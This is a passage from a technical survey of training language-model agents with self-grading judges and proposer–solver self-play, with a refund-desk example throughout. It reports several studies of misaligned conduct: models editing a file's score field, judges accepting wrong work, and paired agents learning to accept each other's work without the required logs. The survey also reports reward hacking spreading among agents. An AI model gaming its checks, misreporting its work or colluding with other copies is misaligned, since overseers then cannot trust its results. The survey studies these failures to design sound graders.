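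Self-reports can be accurate when they don't determine the reward. In *AutoformBench* (2026), a formal proof checker decided whether agents had solved advanced mathematics tasks, and 2,959 of the agents' 2,969 recorded reports agreed with it. All ten errors were false claims of success. *Self-Reports Are Not Verification* (2026) found that models also erred toward overconfidence, but more systematically, about proposals that the environment could score exactly. Selecting the best proposals improved the search without making the reports more accurate.

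Developers already use self-grading in large systems. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using the agent's own network as the reward model for tasks that are hard to verify. The network grades outputs against written criteria, and reinforcement learning trains it to judge as well as to act. DeepSeek argues that the model's reasoning ability makes the scores robust and that the method needs only a small set of human annotations. Those annotations matter a great deal because training can use them to penalise the judge for accepting convincing but wrong work. DeepSeek's description of the method doesn't include how often the judge accepts wrong work, which would directly test whether the scores are robust.

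*AudioRSI* (2026) adds self-grading to a reward for correct answers. A copy of the model compares each reasoning path with the others for the same question, and the path's average result is its self-grading reward. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the group's average is always one half, so the judge can't raise every score, but it can still favour the most persuasive path. With a group-based algorithm such as GRPO, this matters most when every answer is wrong, because the correctness reward is then the same for all of them and only the judge's scores determine which wrong answer the algorithm reinforces.

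### Choosing a grader

An executable check is the best choice wherever one exists. GPT-5's ratio of 20 came from reading programs and predicting whether they would pass tests, and running the tests removes that bias. For the refund desk, the equivalent check is τ-bench's comparison of the final database with the correct one. The agent must not be able to write to where the score is stored. In another IBM Research experiment, models that submitted code in a structured file learned to edit the file's score field.

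Reference answers are nearly as good when the answer is short and unambiguous, as Zhou's control shows, but someone has to get them right. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, experts found that about 3% of the sampled problems had a wrong reference answer or could not be solved as stated. The study focused mainly on correct answers reached by unsound methods, which comparing final answers can't detect. For example, an agent that refuses every refund without looking up the reservation would still get the uninsured customer's case right.

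If neither is possible, the usual advice is to use a judge from a different model family. Zhou's results suggest that this helps only partly. The table shows the share of the Qwen agent's wrong answers that each judge accepted. None of the other judges was used in the training.

| Judge | Before self-grading training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters (the agent's own model) | 65% | 91% |
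| Qwen3, 14 billion | 57% | 77% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 76% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 48% | 57% |
| Panel of three families, all of which must accept | 44% | 55% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, solving the problem itself first | 1.2% | 1.0% |

The Llama judge accepted the fewest wrong answers of the single judges that didn't solve the problem first. But by the end it accepted right answers only eight percentage points more often than wrong ones. When Zhou used the Llama judge as the training reward, its acceptance rate still exceeded the agent's accuracy by about 40 points. Using a judge from another model family removes a model's preference for its own writing, but the judge may make the same mistakes as the agent.

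Panels have the same limit. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five families cut the ratio for GPT-5's programs from 20 to about 4. A panel therefore improves comparisons of finished models, but it is much weaker as a training reward. When Zhou trained the agent to satisfy all three families at once, the share of its wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%.

The last row of the table shows a far larger improvement without a bigger or different model. The judge writes down its own answer before seeing the agent's, and accepts only a match. When it was only told to recompute the answer and reject if unsure, without writing its answer first, it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. As a training reward, this method accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the agent's accuracy didn't rise. The method also needs a judge that can solve the task. A 1.7-billion-parameter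 judge did worse at selecting programs when it had to write its own first.

At the refund desk, the judge would read the policy and the reservation record, write down whether a refund is due, and only then read the conversation. The record has to come from outside the simulation, because if the simulator has invented an insurance record, the judge will write down the wrong answer.

Disguising the author's style is an easier measure for open-ended work. Chen, Wang and colleagues had a third model rewrite both answers in one style before judging, which reduced an eight-billion-parameter Llama model's DBG score from 18.7 to 7.2 points. The rewriting model can introduce errors, and a convincing mistake would remain after the rewrite. For an agent, it may be simpler to remove the closing message and show the judge only the tool calls and their results.

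The evidence for asking the judge to reason longer is less consistent. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that long reasoning reduced harmful self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues, using their added control, found mixed results, including an increase for Qwen models. Pombal and colleagues found no reduction from higher reasoning effort in GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet.

The final test needs a separate grader and new tasks, whatever supplies the reward, and many studies lack even the new tasks. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reviewed 90 studies of self-improving systems and found that only 60% reported results on tasks that were not used to select the system.

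A developer can use code to check whether the agent acted correctly and a model to judge its tone. For example, the reward could be c × (0.8 + 0.2j), where c is 1 if the final database is correct and 0 otherwise, and j is the judge's score for tone, from 0 to 1. A wrongful refund then gets a reward of 0, however well the agent explains it. But tone can still strongly affect training despite its small weight. If all four attempts at a task are correct and the judge gives two of them 1 and the other two 0, the rewards are 1.0 and 0.8. GRPO subtracts the mean of 0.9 and divides by the standard deviation of 0.1, so the advantages are +1 and −1, as large as if two attempts had correctly refused a refund and two had wrongly granted it, all with the same tone. Leaving out that division keeps the judge's influence as small as the developer intended.

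## Letting one model both set tasks and solve them

Even with a reliable grader, training requires tasks. In proposer–solver self-play, a language model writes the tasks as well as solving them, so people don't have to collect them. Some runs have matched the results of training on human-written tasks, while others stopped improving or collapsed. The outcome seems to depend more on what checks the tasks and answers than on whether the proposer and solver share weights.

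### Who writes the task and who knows the answer

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained one set of weights in both roles on programming puzzles:

1. The proposer reads a few of its earlier tasks and writes a new Python program with an input.
2. Python runs the program. The system keeps the task only if the program finishes without an error, avoids a list of risky packages and returns the same output twice.
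3. The solver sees part of the task and works out the rest. It may have to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits a set of examples.
4. Python checks the answer, and a correct one earns 1.

The proposer never needs to know the answer, because Python computes it. To estimate the difficulty, the solver attempts the task several times. If s is the share of correct attempts, the proposer earns

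r = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and r = 1 − s otherwise

When one model both sets tasks and solves them, it could in principle gain reward by failing. The combined reward for each task is (1 − s) + λs, where s is the solver's success rate and λ is the weight on solving. If λ is below 1, this total rises as s falls. The training algorithm avoids this incentive by crediting each answer only with its own correctness and each task only with the proposer's reward.

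Starting from a single trivial program, this training raised a seven-billion-parameter Qwen coding model's score across coding and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2% to 50.4%. The best comparison model, trained on human-written tasks, scored 48.6%. Mathematics improved most, from 23.9% to 39.1%, although every training task was a program. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model gained only 3.2 points.

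Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, removed the code executor and had the proposer write mathematics questions. *R-Zero* starts both roles from the same base model but gives them separate weights. Each role stays frozen while the other trains, as *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) describes. The solver answers each question several times, and its most common answer counts as correct. If p is the share of attempts that gave that answer, the proposer earns

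r = max(0, 1 − 2|p − ½| − λ|C|/B)

Here |C| is the number of similarly worded questions in a batch of B, including the question itself, and λ is 1. This last term penalises repetition. The solver then trains on questions where p is close to one half and receives a reward of 1 when its answer matches the majority answer. Huang and colleagues report a gain of 3.81 points on general reasoning for an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model after three iterations.

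The table compares the two rewards for eight attempts, leaving out the repetition penalty. The count is the number of correct answers for Absolute Zero and the number of matching answers for R-Zero.

| Attempts out of eight | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

Absolute Zero favours the hardest tasks that the solver can sometimes do, while R-Zero favours tasks on which the solver's answers split evenly. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) gave Absolute Zero a reward that peaks at a 50% success rate. Final accuracy fell by 2%, so R-Zero's gains probably don't come from the shape of its reward. The more important difference is that R-Zero measures agreement among the solver's answers, which is possible without a correct answer.

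### A question with no answer can earn full marks

Suppose the proposer writes, "A customer with an economy ticket wants to cancel because her plans have changed. Is she due a refund?" The answer depends on when she bought the ticket, which the question leaves out. Four of the solver's eight attempts assume she bought it today and answer yes, while the other four assume she bought it last week and answer no. Then p is one half, and the reward before the repetition penalty is 1 − 2|½ − ½| = 1. In a batch of 100 with no similar questions, the penalty is only 0.01.

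A well-posed question that the solver gets right half the time could earn the same reward, and the difficulty filter keeps both questions. If the system breaks the tie in favour of "yes", the next four attempts that say yes earn 1 and the next four that say no earn 0. The solver learns nothing about the refund policy from this question and becomes more likely to say yes when it doesn't know the purchase date.

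Other measures of disagreement have the same weakness. The method in *Beyond Uncertainty* adds a reward for disagreement between several versions of the solver, but a missing purchase date would make those versions disagree too. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) similarly argues that R-Zero's reward measures the solver's confusion, which doesn't show that solving the question would improve the solver's use of tools.

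In practice, wrong answers may be a bigger problem than unanswerable questions. Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, ran a version of R-Zero for five iterations and had GPT-4.1-mini check the final questions. With an eight-billion-parameter model, 510 questions fell within the intended range of difficulty. GPT-4.1-mini judged 91% of them well posed but agreed with the proposer's answer to only 32%. The solver was rewarded for matching the proposer's stated answer, even when that answer was wrong. Across all their runs, the proposer's accuracy fell from 56–81% in the first iteration to 32–39% in the last.

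*JURY-RL* (2026) uses the majority vote to propose an answer and a verifier to check it. If the verifier can't confirm the answer, the method penalises the majority answer and gives credit to the others. This could help when a minority answer is correct. For the refund question, it would only replace an unjustified "yes" with an unjustified "no", so discarding the question would be better. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge as a third role, which introduces the self-grading problems described in the previous section.

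### Filtering the tasks and grounding the reward

A developer can ground self-play by admitting only tasks that have a definite answer, and by checking the solver's answers against real results to set the reward. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, varied these two methods separately. They trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as both task-setter and solver to predict the output of Python programs. They repeated the experiment in a small artificial language with 15 operators, where a valid program always returns one integer.

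The filter admitted a Python program only if it ran and gave the same output twice. A grounded solver received a reward for matching the executed output, while an ungrounded solver's reward was the share of its 16 attempts that gave the same answer. The proposer's reward was 1 minus the solver's success rate, which was measured against the executed output for a grounded proposer and against the proposer's own predicted output for an ungrounded one.

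Before training, the model scored about 14% on the Python task and 53% on the artificial language. The table shows the scores after training.

| Filter | Proposer | Solver | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Grounded | Grounded | 71% | 61% |
| On | Grounded | Ungrounded | 67% | 63% |
| On | Ungrounded | Ungrounded | 67% | 60% |
| Off | Grounded | Grounded | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Ungrounded | Grounded | 0.6% | 58% |
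| Off | Grounded | Ungrounded | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Ungrounded | Ungrounded | 0.7% | 18% |

Every combination of rewards improved the model when the filter was on, even when neither role's reward used executed results. Without the filter, every Python run collapsed. Pu and colleagues conclude that filtering matters more than the design of the reward. But the filter relies on execution, so the experiment doesn't show that self-play can work without any grounding.

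Comparing the two languages shows two ways to fail. Without the filter, the Python proposer wrote programs whose output depended on details such as random ordering or how the computer displayed a decimal. The "correct" output could then change between runs, so even a grounded reward was uninformative. The artificial language rules out such programs, and its grounded solvers stayed near their starting score.

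The ungrounded solvers failed in both languages because agreement was easier to learn than accuracy. On the Python task, the solver learned to give the same wrong answer in every attempt. Within about 200 steps, agreement exceeded accuracy by almost 100 percentage points. Once every attempt agrees, the advantages are all zero, so training no longer corrects the answer.

Pu and colleagues describe the filter as redundant for grounded solvers in the artificial language. But it may still have helped, since in the table the fully grounded run scored 61% with the filter and 50% without it. The test had only 150 questions, so each score has a margin of error of about eight points.

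On the unfiltered Python task, an ungrounded solver collapsed faster with a grounded proposer than with an ungrounded one. Pu and colleagues attribute this to the grounded proposer's concentration on clear, well-structured programs, for which the solver can easily settle on a consistent answer, whether or not it is right. At the refund desk, a series of tidy, similar cases might likewise make it easy to learn to refuse every request.

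Another possible cause is the reward formula. As Pu and colleagues write it, the formula gives the proposer a reward of 1 when the solver gets a task wrong every time, whereas Absolute Zero gives 0. A grounded proposer could therefore learn to write tasks on which the solver repeatedly gives the same wrong answer. The result may also be specific to Python. In the artificial language, the run with a grounded proposer finished at 38%, compared with 18% for the run with an ungrounded one.

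### How much a filter can leak

Pu and colleagues also let the filter admit each invalid Python program with probability ε, using ungrounded rewards for both roles. At ε = 0.05, the gap between agreement and accuracy on training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but test accuracy fell only from 67.4% to 66.8%. Test accuracy was still 65.1% at ε = 0.20 but only 0.4% at ε = 0.40. A broader average that included other kinds of coding task did not reflect this collapse. At ε = 0.40 it was 32.9%, slightly above its starting value.

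Training on a fixed set of tasks can tolerate more noise. Pu and colleagues cite Plesner and colleagues (2026), who found that a verifier with up to 15% wrong labels preserved most of the benefit. In self-play, a leak can get worse without any change to the filter. If a share v of the proposals is valid, the invalid share of the admitted tasks is

(1 − v)ε / (v + (1 − v)ε)

With ε = 0.05, about 5% of accepted proposals are invalid when half of all proposals are valid, but 31% are invalid when only a tenth are valid. As the proposer gets worse, it therefore contaminates a growing share of its own training data.

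Relaxing the filter later in training didn't help either. In one run, Pu and colleagues kept it strict for 150 steps and then allowed a 5% leak. By step 500, accuracy was 48.1%, compared with 68.6% for the strict run. A 5% leak from the start had done little damage, so some of this difference may be variation between runs.

Late in the run with the strict filter, fewer than 1% of proposed tasks entered training, and learning stalled after the solver had exhausted the older tasks. Pu and colleagues think this happened because there were too few tasks at the right difficulty. They suggest adding tasks from outside the loop instead of weakening the filter.

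### Tasks that are valid but useless

A task can have a definite answer and still be useless for training. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, using Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. They wanted a seven-billion-parameter model to prove as many of 3,323 theorems as possible. For each unsolved theorem, the proposer wrote a simpler, related one. The solver tried to prove both, and the Lean compiler checked every proof.

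The proposer earned a reward of 1 − s, where s is the solver's success rate, but nothing for theorems that the solver never proved or for the easiest 30% in each batch. When this was its only reward, it increasingly proposed artificially complicated theorems. More than 80% of them ended in a chain of alternatives, such as "A or B or C", compared with fewer than 10% of the original theorems. Their conclusions grew to nearly ten times the original length. These theorems gave the solver far more that it could learn to prove, but helped it less with the theorems that mattered.

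Bailey and colleagues added a third role, the Guide, which scores each new theorem:

Guide score = max(0, relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy))

Relevance to the unsolved theorem ranges from 0 to 5 and complexity from 0 to 4. Redundancy is 1 if the theorem contains unnecessary assumptions and 0 otherwise. A complexity of 3 or 4 sets the Guide score to zero. The proposer's reward is the Guide score multiplied by the difficulty reward, so the proposer gets no reward for a theorem that complex, even if its difficulty is ideal.

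With the Guide, the proposer kept writing theorems of normal length and structure. Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to each run to estimate what share of the target theorems the model would eventually prove. The estimate was 67.1% with the Guide and 65.5% without it. Their fits vary by about 1.1%, so the long-run benefit is uncertain, but the guided run was ahead throughout the training they observed. After 6.3 million attempts, the model had proved more theorems than a 671-billion-parameter model from the same series could prove with four attempts at each.

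The guided run also proved almost 10% of the 1,346 theorems that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved. It used eight million attempts, while the ordinary run used four million.

Giving the same model a third role evidently helped here, but the three roles don't share weights, even though they start from one model. The Guide also stays frozen, so it could not adapt to favour the proposer. The scoring rules also contain human judgement, because Bailey and colleagues repeatedly read the generated theorems and rewrote the Guide's instructions to penalise the faults they found.

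The Lean checker determined every solver reward and success rate. If the Guide overrated a theorem, the solver might waste time on it, but an invalid proof still received no reward. The proposer also couldn't gain reward from a false theorem, since the solver would never prove it. Even without the Guide, the method beat ordinary reinforcement learning by a clear margin.

Lean could not judge whether a theorem was useful. The link to unsolved problems provided much of that judgment. When Bailey and colleagues removed both that link and the Guide, self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning, even though Lean still checked every proof. They did not test the Guide without Lean, and the collapse of Pu and colleagues' unfiltered runs makes it doubtful that the Guide alone would be enough. Bailey and colleagues are more hopeful, because people learn from problems they set themselves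 even though they can't verify solutions perfectly.

### Training the proposer without losing variety

The simplest way to stop a proposer from drifting is to freeze it. Chae and colleagues tried this with Absolute Zero and found that the three-billion-parameter model kept higher entropy, meaning its outputs stayed more varied. They suggest that updating one set of weights for both roles makes the model's outputs lose variety faster. When the proposer was not frozen, its outputs stayed more varied than the solver's.

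But a frozen proposer can't adapt as the solver improves. In Bailey and colleagues' experiment, the solver soon mastered the kind of theorem that a frozen proposer wrote, and the run finished with worse results than the one with a trained proposer and no Guide.

*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a larger benefit from training the proposer. One eight-billion-parameter language model plays both roles and learns to turn business problems into equations and code. As proposer, it writes a problem description, a mathematical model and code, and separate optimisation software solves the mathematical model to get the correct answer. As solver, it sees only the description. The language model averaged 81.6% across six benchmarks when trained in both roles, compared with 75.1% when trained only as solver.

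Training only the solver's role also made the proposer's code more accurate, which is evidence that skills pass between roles through shared weights. The study didn't test separate weights, so it can't show whether sharing them works better.

Jiang and colleagues use two safeguards that would suit other tasks. They limit the number of stored problems with the same structure, such as the same numbers of variables and constraints. They also discard every problem that the solver never gets right, which probably removes many problems whose descriptions leave out a constraint. The optimisation software can't detect these omissions because it never reads the descriptions.

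Dineen and colleagues preserved variety by blocking a random 15% or 25% of the proposer's vocabulary in each batch, except for tokens needed for formatting. The blocked tokens kept changing, so the proposer could not rely on one fixed template.

| Solver's average score | Four billion parameters | Eight billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.1% | 38.9% |
| Self-play with the full vocabulary | 38.3% | 39.4% |
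| 15% blocked | 39.3% | 41.1% |
| 25% blocked | 36.5% | 43.8% |

The larger model had gained almost nothing from ordinary self-play and benefited most from blocking tokens. The share of its questions in the intended difficulty range rose from 6.4% to 17.6%. But the stronger blocking setting hurt the smaller model, and blocking also made the proposer's answers somewhat less accurate.

Without blocking, nearly all of the loss happened between the first and second iterations. R-Zero's repetition penalty did not prevent it, and measures based on shared wording barely changed, because the proposer was writing the same few kinds of question in different words.

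### Scores that rise and then collapse

A run can look successful for some time before it fails. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) continued R-Zero for 15 rounds with a four-billion-parameter model. Accuracy peaked in round 4 and began to decline in round 9. Entropy, variation in the rewards and two measures of how varied the wording was all fluctuated, but none clearly predicted the decline.

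They propose a measure of how much each round adds. A small language model trains on the questions and answers of the previous round, and then scores how hard it finds each text to predict. If ℓ is the average difficulty, the information gain of round t is

Cₜ = ℓ(round t) − ℓ(round t − 1)

The gain reached zero in round 3, one round before the peak. The stopping rule ends training when the gain stays below a tenth of its first value for two rounds in a row. The gain measures novelty, not truth, so a steady supply of new but unanswerable questions could keep it high. A low gain is therefore a better reason to stop training than a high gain is to continue.

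Training can also collapse with a real grader and fixed tasks. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming problems without a proposer, rewarding code that passed a grader. In one long run, the success rate rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 steps, then fell to nearly zero by step 200. Shorter runs with several random seeds showed the same rise and fall.

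Lin used REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than GRPO that doesn't compare attempts at the same problem. In chains of ten short runs, each starting from the model the previous run produced, the final success rate averaged 11.8% with REINFORCE and 20.7% with GRPO. With both algorithms, the success rate still fell about 17 points between the best and last steps of a typical short run. The strict filter that worked for Pu and colleagues may therefore not work with other algorithms and tasks.

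Early stopping raised REINFORCE's final average to 22.2%. Lin carried forward the best checkpoint from each short run and limited the next run to three steps past the step where that checkpoint occurred. With GRPO, early stopping gave only 17.0% over three chains, because one chain collapsed to zero in its last run.

The algorithm used to train the solver can also leave the proposer with little reward. When Bailey and colleagues trained the solver with CISPO, an algorithm related to GRPO, its answers quickly lost variety. It then solved most problems either every time or never, and the proposer gets no reward in either case. The solver's answers stayed varied under an algorithm that trained it only on correct proofs of problems with a success rate of 50% or less.

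### What to fix before a run and what to watch during it

The most important decision before a run is what determines the correct answer. At the refund desk, the proposer could write a reservation record and a customer's story, while fixed code applies the airline's policy to the record. The proposer should not be able to change that code, or it could invent rules that raise its reward. The filter would reject a record without a purchase date because it would cause an error.

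The filter should also check that the agent can discover every fact the policy code uses, from the customer or by looking up the reservation. Otherwise, a task can have a definite answer that the agent cannot find. Two test runs are too few to reliably catch randomness in the code. A program that returns "refund" or "refuse" with equal probability passes a two-run check half the time, but passes a ten-run check only once in 512 times.

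Real tasks that the agent can't yet solve guide the proposer, as the unsolved theorems did in Lean. The developer should keep a separate set of real tasks out of training entirely. The developer also needs a rule for when to stop training and enough saved checkpoints to return to the best one.

| Measure during the run | Warning sign | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the solver's answers, minus their checked accuracy | The gap widens | The solver is learning to agree on wrong answers |
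| Share of proposals that enter training | It falls towards zero | The proposer has run out of suitable tasks |
| Share of tasks solved every time or never | It rises | The proposer is losing its reward signal |
| Length, structure and subject of the tasks | They drift away from real tasks | The proposer is exploiting the difficulty reward |
| Accuracy on the reserved tasks | It falls below its earlier peak | Training has continued for too long |

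It is best to report results on the reserved tasks by type, since Pu and colleagues' broad average hid a complete collapse on the task being trained. The checks also need to be frequent, because the decline in Lin's 20-step runs typically began around step 17, and a test at the end of each run came too late to prevent it.

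## Testing whether copies of one model accept each other's errors

Self-play can teach a model to agree with itself on wrong answers. Something similar can happen when one copy of a model checks another copy's work. Wrong work can get past the checker in three ways.

| Route | Example at the refund desk | Observation that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared blind spots | The agent misreads a rule, and its copy misreads the rule in the same way | Errors pass on the very first check with the author hidden, and a different model catches more of them |
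| Learned acceptance | Feedback has taught the checker that rejecting work seldom pays | Few errors pass at first and many pass later; clearing the checker's memory or restoring its old weights reverses the change |
| Deliberate favouring | The checker sees the error but accepts the work because a copy did it | The same work passes more often under a copy's name than under another model's |

A checker may accept more work labelled as a copy's because it favours copies or because it treats the label as evidence that the work is correct. To distinguish these explanations, the developer can separately ask the checker whether the work contains an error. Favouring is the better explanation if the checker identifies the error and still accepts the work, but only when it is labelled as a copy's.

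### What a shared blind spot costs

Suppose the refund agent errs in 10% of cases. If an independent checker misses 20% of those errors, 0.10 × 0.20 = 2% of cases get through with an error. If a copy of the agent misses 60%, 6% get through. Adding a second independent checker that also misses 20% lowers the rate from 2% to 0.4%, but adding a second copy that misses exactly the same errors as the first leaves it at 6%.

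Even this copy catches 40% of the errors. According to *VeriHarness* (2026), a model can find mistakes in its own work by concentrating on one claim, looking up a source it did not use in its first attempt, or comparing several attempts that disagree.

Suppose the checker solves the task itself and accepts only a matching answer. It then misses an error only when it makes the same one:

miss rate = P(checker wrong | agent wrong) × P(same wrong answer | both wrong)

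Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured the second factor on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, pairs drawn from 71 models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 33% by chance. On another, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. If a checker is wrong on half of the questions the agent gets wrong, and gives the agent's answer in 60% of those cases, it misses 30% of the agent's errors.

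Sharing a company added 6.6 percentage points to two models' agreement on the larger leaderboard, and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. On the smaller one, a shared company added only 2.2 points. Accuracy mattered more there, with the study's regression putting agreement about 13.5 points higher when both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average. Two strong models from different companies may therefore share more errors than two weak ones from the same company.

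More recent tests also found strong agreement in errors across models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Some of that correlation would exist without a shared flaw, because every sensible forecaster errs in the same direction when an unlikely event happens.

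Models seem to differ more when they judge other models' work. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 was too strict on coding tasks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 were more permissive. On research tasks, GPT-5.4 became permissive, while Claude was the strict one.

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of tasks to compare how well models check their own answers, those of related models and those of unrelated ones. They measured how much more accurate the accepted answers were than all the answers together. This gain was smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from other families. Stronger models were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family. This may be partly because a strong model's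 remaining errors are probably harder to spot. Some models had also already checked their work while solving. Qwen3 did so in 96% of its outputs, which leaves fewer errors for a second check to find.

The evidence for shared blind spots is therefore good, but a different model is only a partial remedy.

### Errors that pass on many tasks

A blind spot does more damage in training if the same error passes on many tasks. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) tested this in *Wrong the Same Way* with a tiny model of about 100,000 parameters that learned to multiply single digits. For each of 64 problems, the grader accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. In some runs each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, and in others the same wrong answer was accepted for all 64.

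| | Wrong share of accepted answers | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.8% | 44.1% |
| After training, a different wrong answer for each problem | 2.5% | 97.4% |
| After training, the same wrong answer for every problem | 16.0% | 84.0% |

The grader accepted equally many wrong answers in both cases. The results differ because the model uses the same weights for every problem, so making an answer more likely on one problem tends to make it more likely on others. Training raises a wrong answer's probability on problems where the grader accepts it and lowers it on problems where the grader rejects it, and these effects carry over between problems. As a rough rule, training makes a wrong answer more likely overall if the grader accepts that answer more often than it accepts the model's answers in general.

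Suppose the judge at the refund desk accepts 80% of the wrongful refunds that come with a confident account of the policy. Training then favours the confident account if the judge accepts 50% of all conversations, but discourages it if the judge accepts 90%.

When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own parameters, it no longer mattered how many problems accepted the same wrong answer. The effect depends on weights shared between tasks, so giving the judge separate weights would not remove it. With one common wrong answer, the share of wrong answers ended between 2% and 56% across ten runs, with a median of 11%, slightly below where it started. With a larger learning rate, it rose by 60 percentage points on average.

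The experiment used a fixed grader rather than a copy of the model, but its results still suggest a reason to worry about copies, because their blind spots are likely to recur from task to task. The results also suggest fixing repeated errors first, since two corrections to the grader that removed the same number of errors led to true accuracies up to 38 points apart.

### Learning that acceptance pays

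In *PROVE*, Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of agents that check each other's work over ten episodes, in an environment that Shi and colleagues (2026) built. In each episode, both agents complete a task, exchange messages, and accept or reject each other's work. Under the rules, an agent may accept only after receiving its partner's complete work log. But a log typically has 3,000 to 17,000 characters and the messages can carry only about 1,000, so the agents should always reject.

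The feedback favors breaking the rule. A verdict earns 10 points if it matches whether the partner's work was correct. If the work is correct with probability p, accepting earns 10p points on average and rejecting earns 10(1 − p), so accepting scores higher whenever p is above one half. In this environment p is about 0.87, so accepting without checking earns an average of 8.7 points, while following the rule and rejecting earns 1.3.

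A penalty for accepting wrong work has to be large to change this. Suppose a verdict earns +1 if it matches and −1 if it doesn't, with an extra penalty λ for accepting wrong work. Rejecting pays better only if

λ > (4p − 2)/(1 − p)

The penalty must exceed about 11 at p = 0.87 and 36 at p = 0.95. As the agents become more reliable, the feedback gives them a stronger incentive to stop checking.

Luo and colleagues ran ten pairs of Qwen3.6-27B agents, which gradually began to accept each other's work without the logs. The number of pairs that did so rose from none in the first episode to one in the second, two in the third, six in the fourth, seven in the fifth and all ten in the sixth. The agents wrote private notes after each episode. When the feedback indicated that a rejection was wrong, they relaxed the rule in 78% of their notes, and 72% of those notes led to an acceptance in the next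 episode.

About 13% of the work in these runs was wrong, and 10.5% of all verdicts accepted wrong work. The agents therefore accepted about four-fifths of the errors, compared with 60% for the copy in the earlier example.

The table shows how often both agents in a pair accepted without the logs. The two agents always ran on the same model.

| Model | Episodes in which both accept | Tasks solved correctly |
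|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 83% | 88.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% | 91.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 65% | 87.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 56% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41% | 84.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B after PROVE training | 1% | 87.0% |

PROVE trains the agents on a reward that depends on evidence. Without the complete log, rejecting the work earns 0 and accepting it earns −1, even if the work is correct. With the log, a correct verdict earns +1 and a wrong one earns −1. A simple program checks whether the log arrived, so neither agent can influence that part of the reward. The agents still see the old feedback, but the training reward ignores it.

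Training took 192 runs of six episodes. Afterwards the agents still accepted 92.3% of the work that came with a complete log, almost the same as before, so they had not simply learned to reject work. PROVE also rewards each agent for solving its own task, because the same weights are used for solving tasks and checking work. After four updates, task accuracy was 86.7% with this reward and 80.8% without it.

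Both agents in these pairs share the same weights, but learned acceptance doesn't depend on shared weights. When Luo and colleagues paired a trained agent with an untrained one, the trained agent accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, and the untrained agent did so in 69.0%.

Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, gives stronger evidence from the same environment. He let pairs of agents learn to accept each other's work and then changed one condition at a time:

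- **Reward:** told that the rewards had stopped, pairs of GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still both accepted in 56%, 100% and 97% of episodes.
- **Memory:** when Cahyono also erased both agents' memories, acceptance without the logs stopped in every pair, although the weights had not changed.
- **Partner:** with the rewards still running, he replaced one agent with a newcomer from a different model. The pair returned to mutual acceptance within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs, compared with 38 of 90 when both agents were new.
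- **Evidence:** when complete logs could be sent, the agents accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of deliberately faulty work.

The last result rules out a blind spot, since the agents recognised the faults once they could see the logs. Of the three routes, learned acceptance has the clearest causal evidence, but that evidence comes mainly from one game with a rule that nobody can satisfy, and the agents learned through memory. If a developer trained a judge on the same feedback, the reward would probably build the same acceptance into the judge's weights, much as reward can affect a simulator through shared weights. Clearing the judge's memory would not remove that acceptance.

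### How accepted cheating spreads

An accepted error can also influence agents that had no part in it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions prohibited code aimed at particular tests and required agents to report a task they could not complete.

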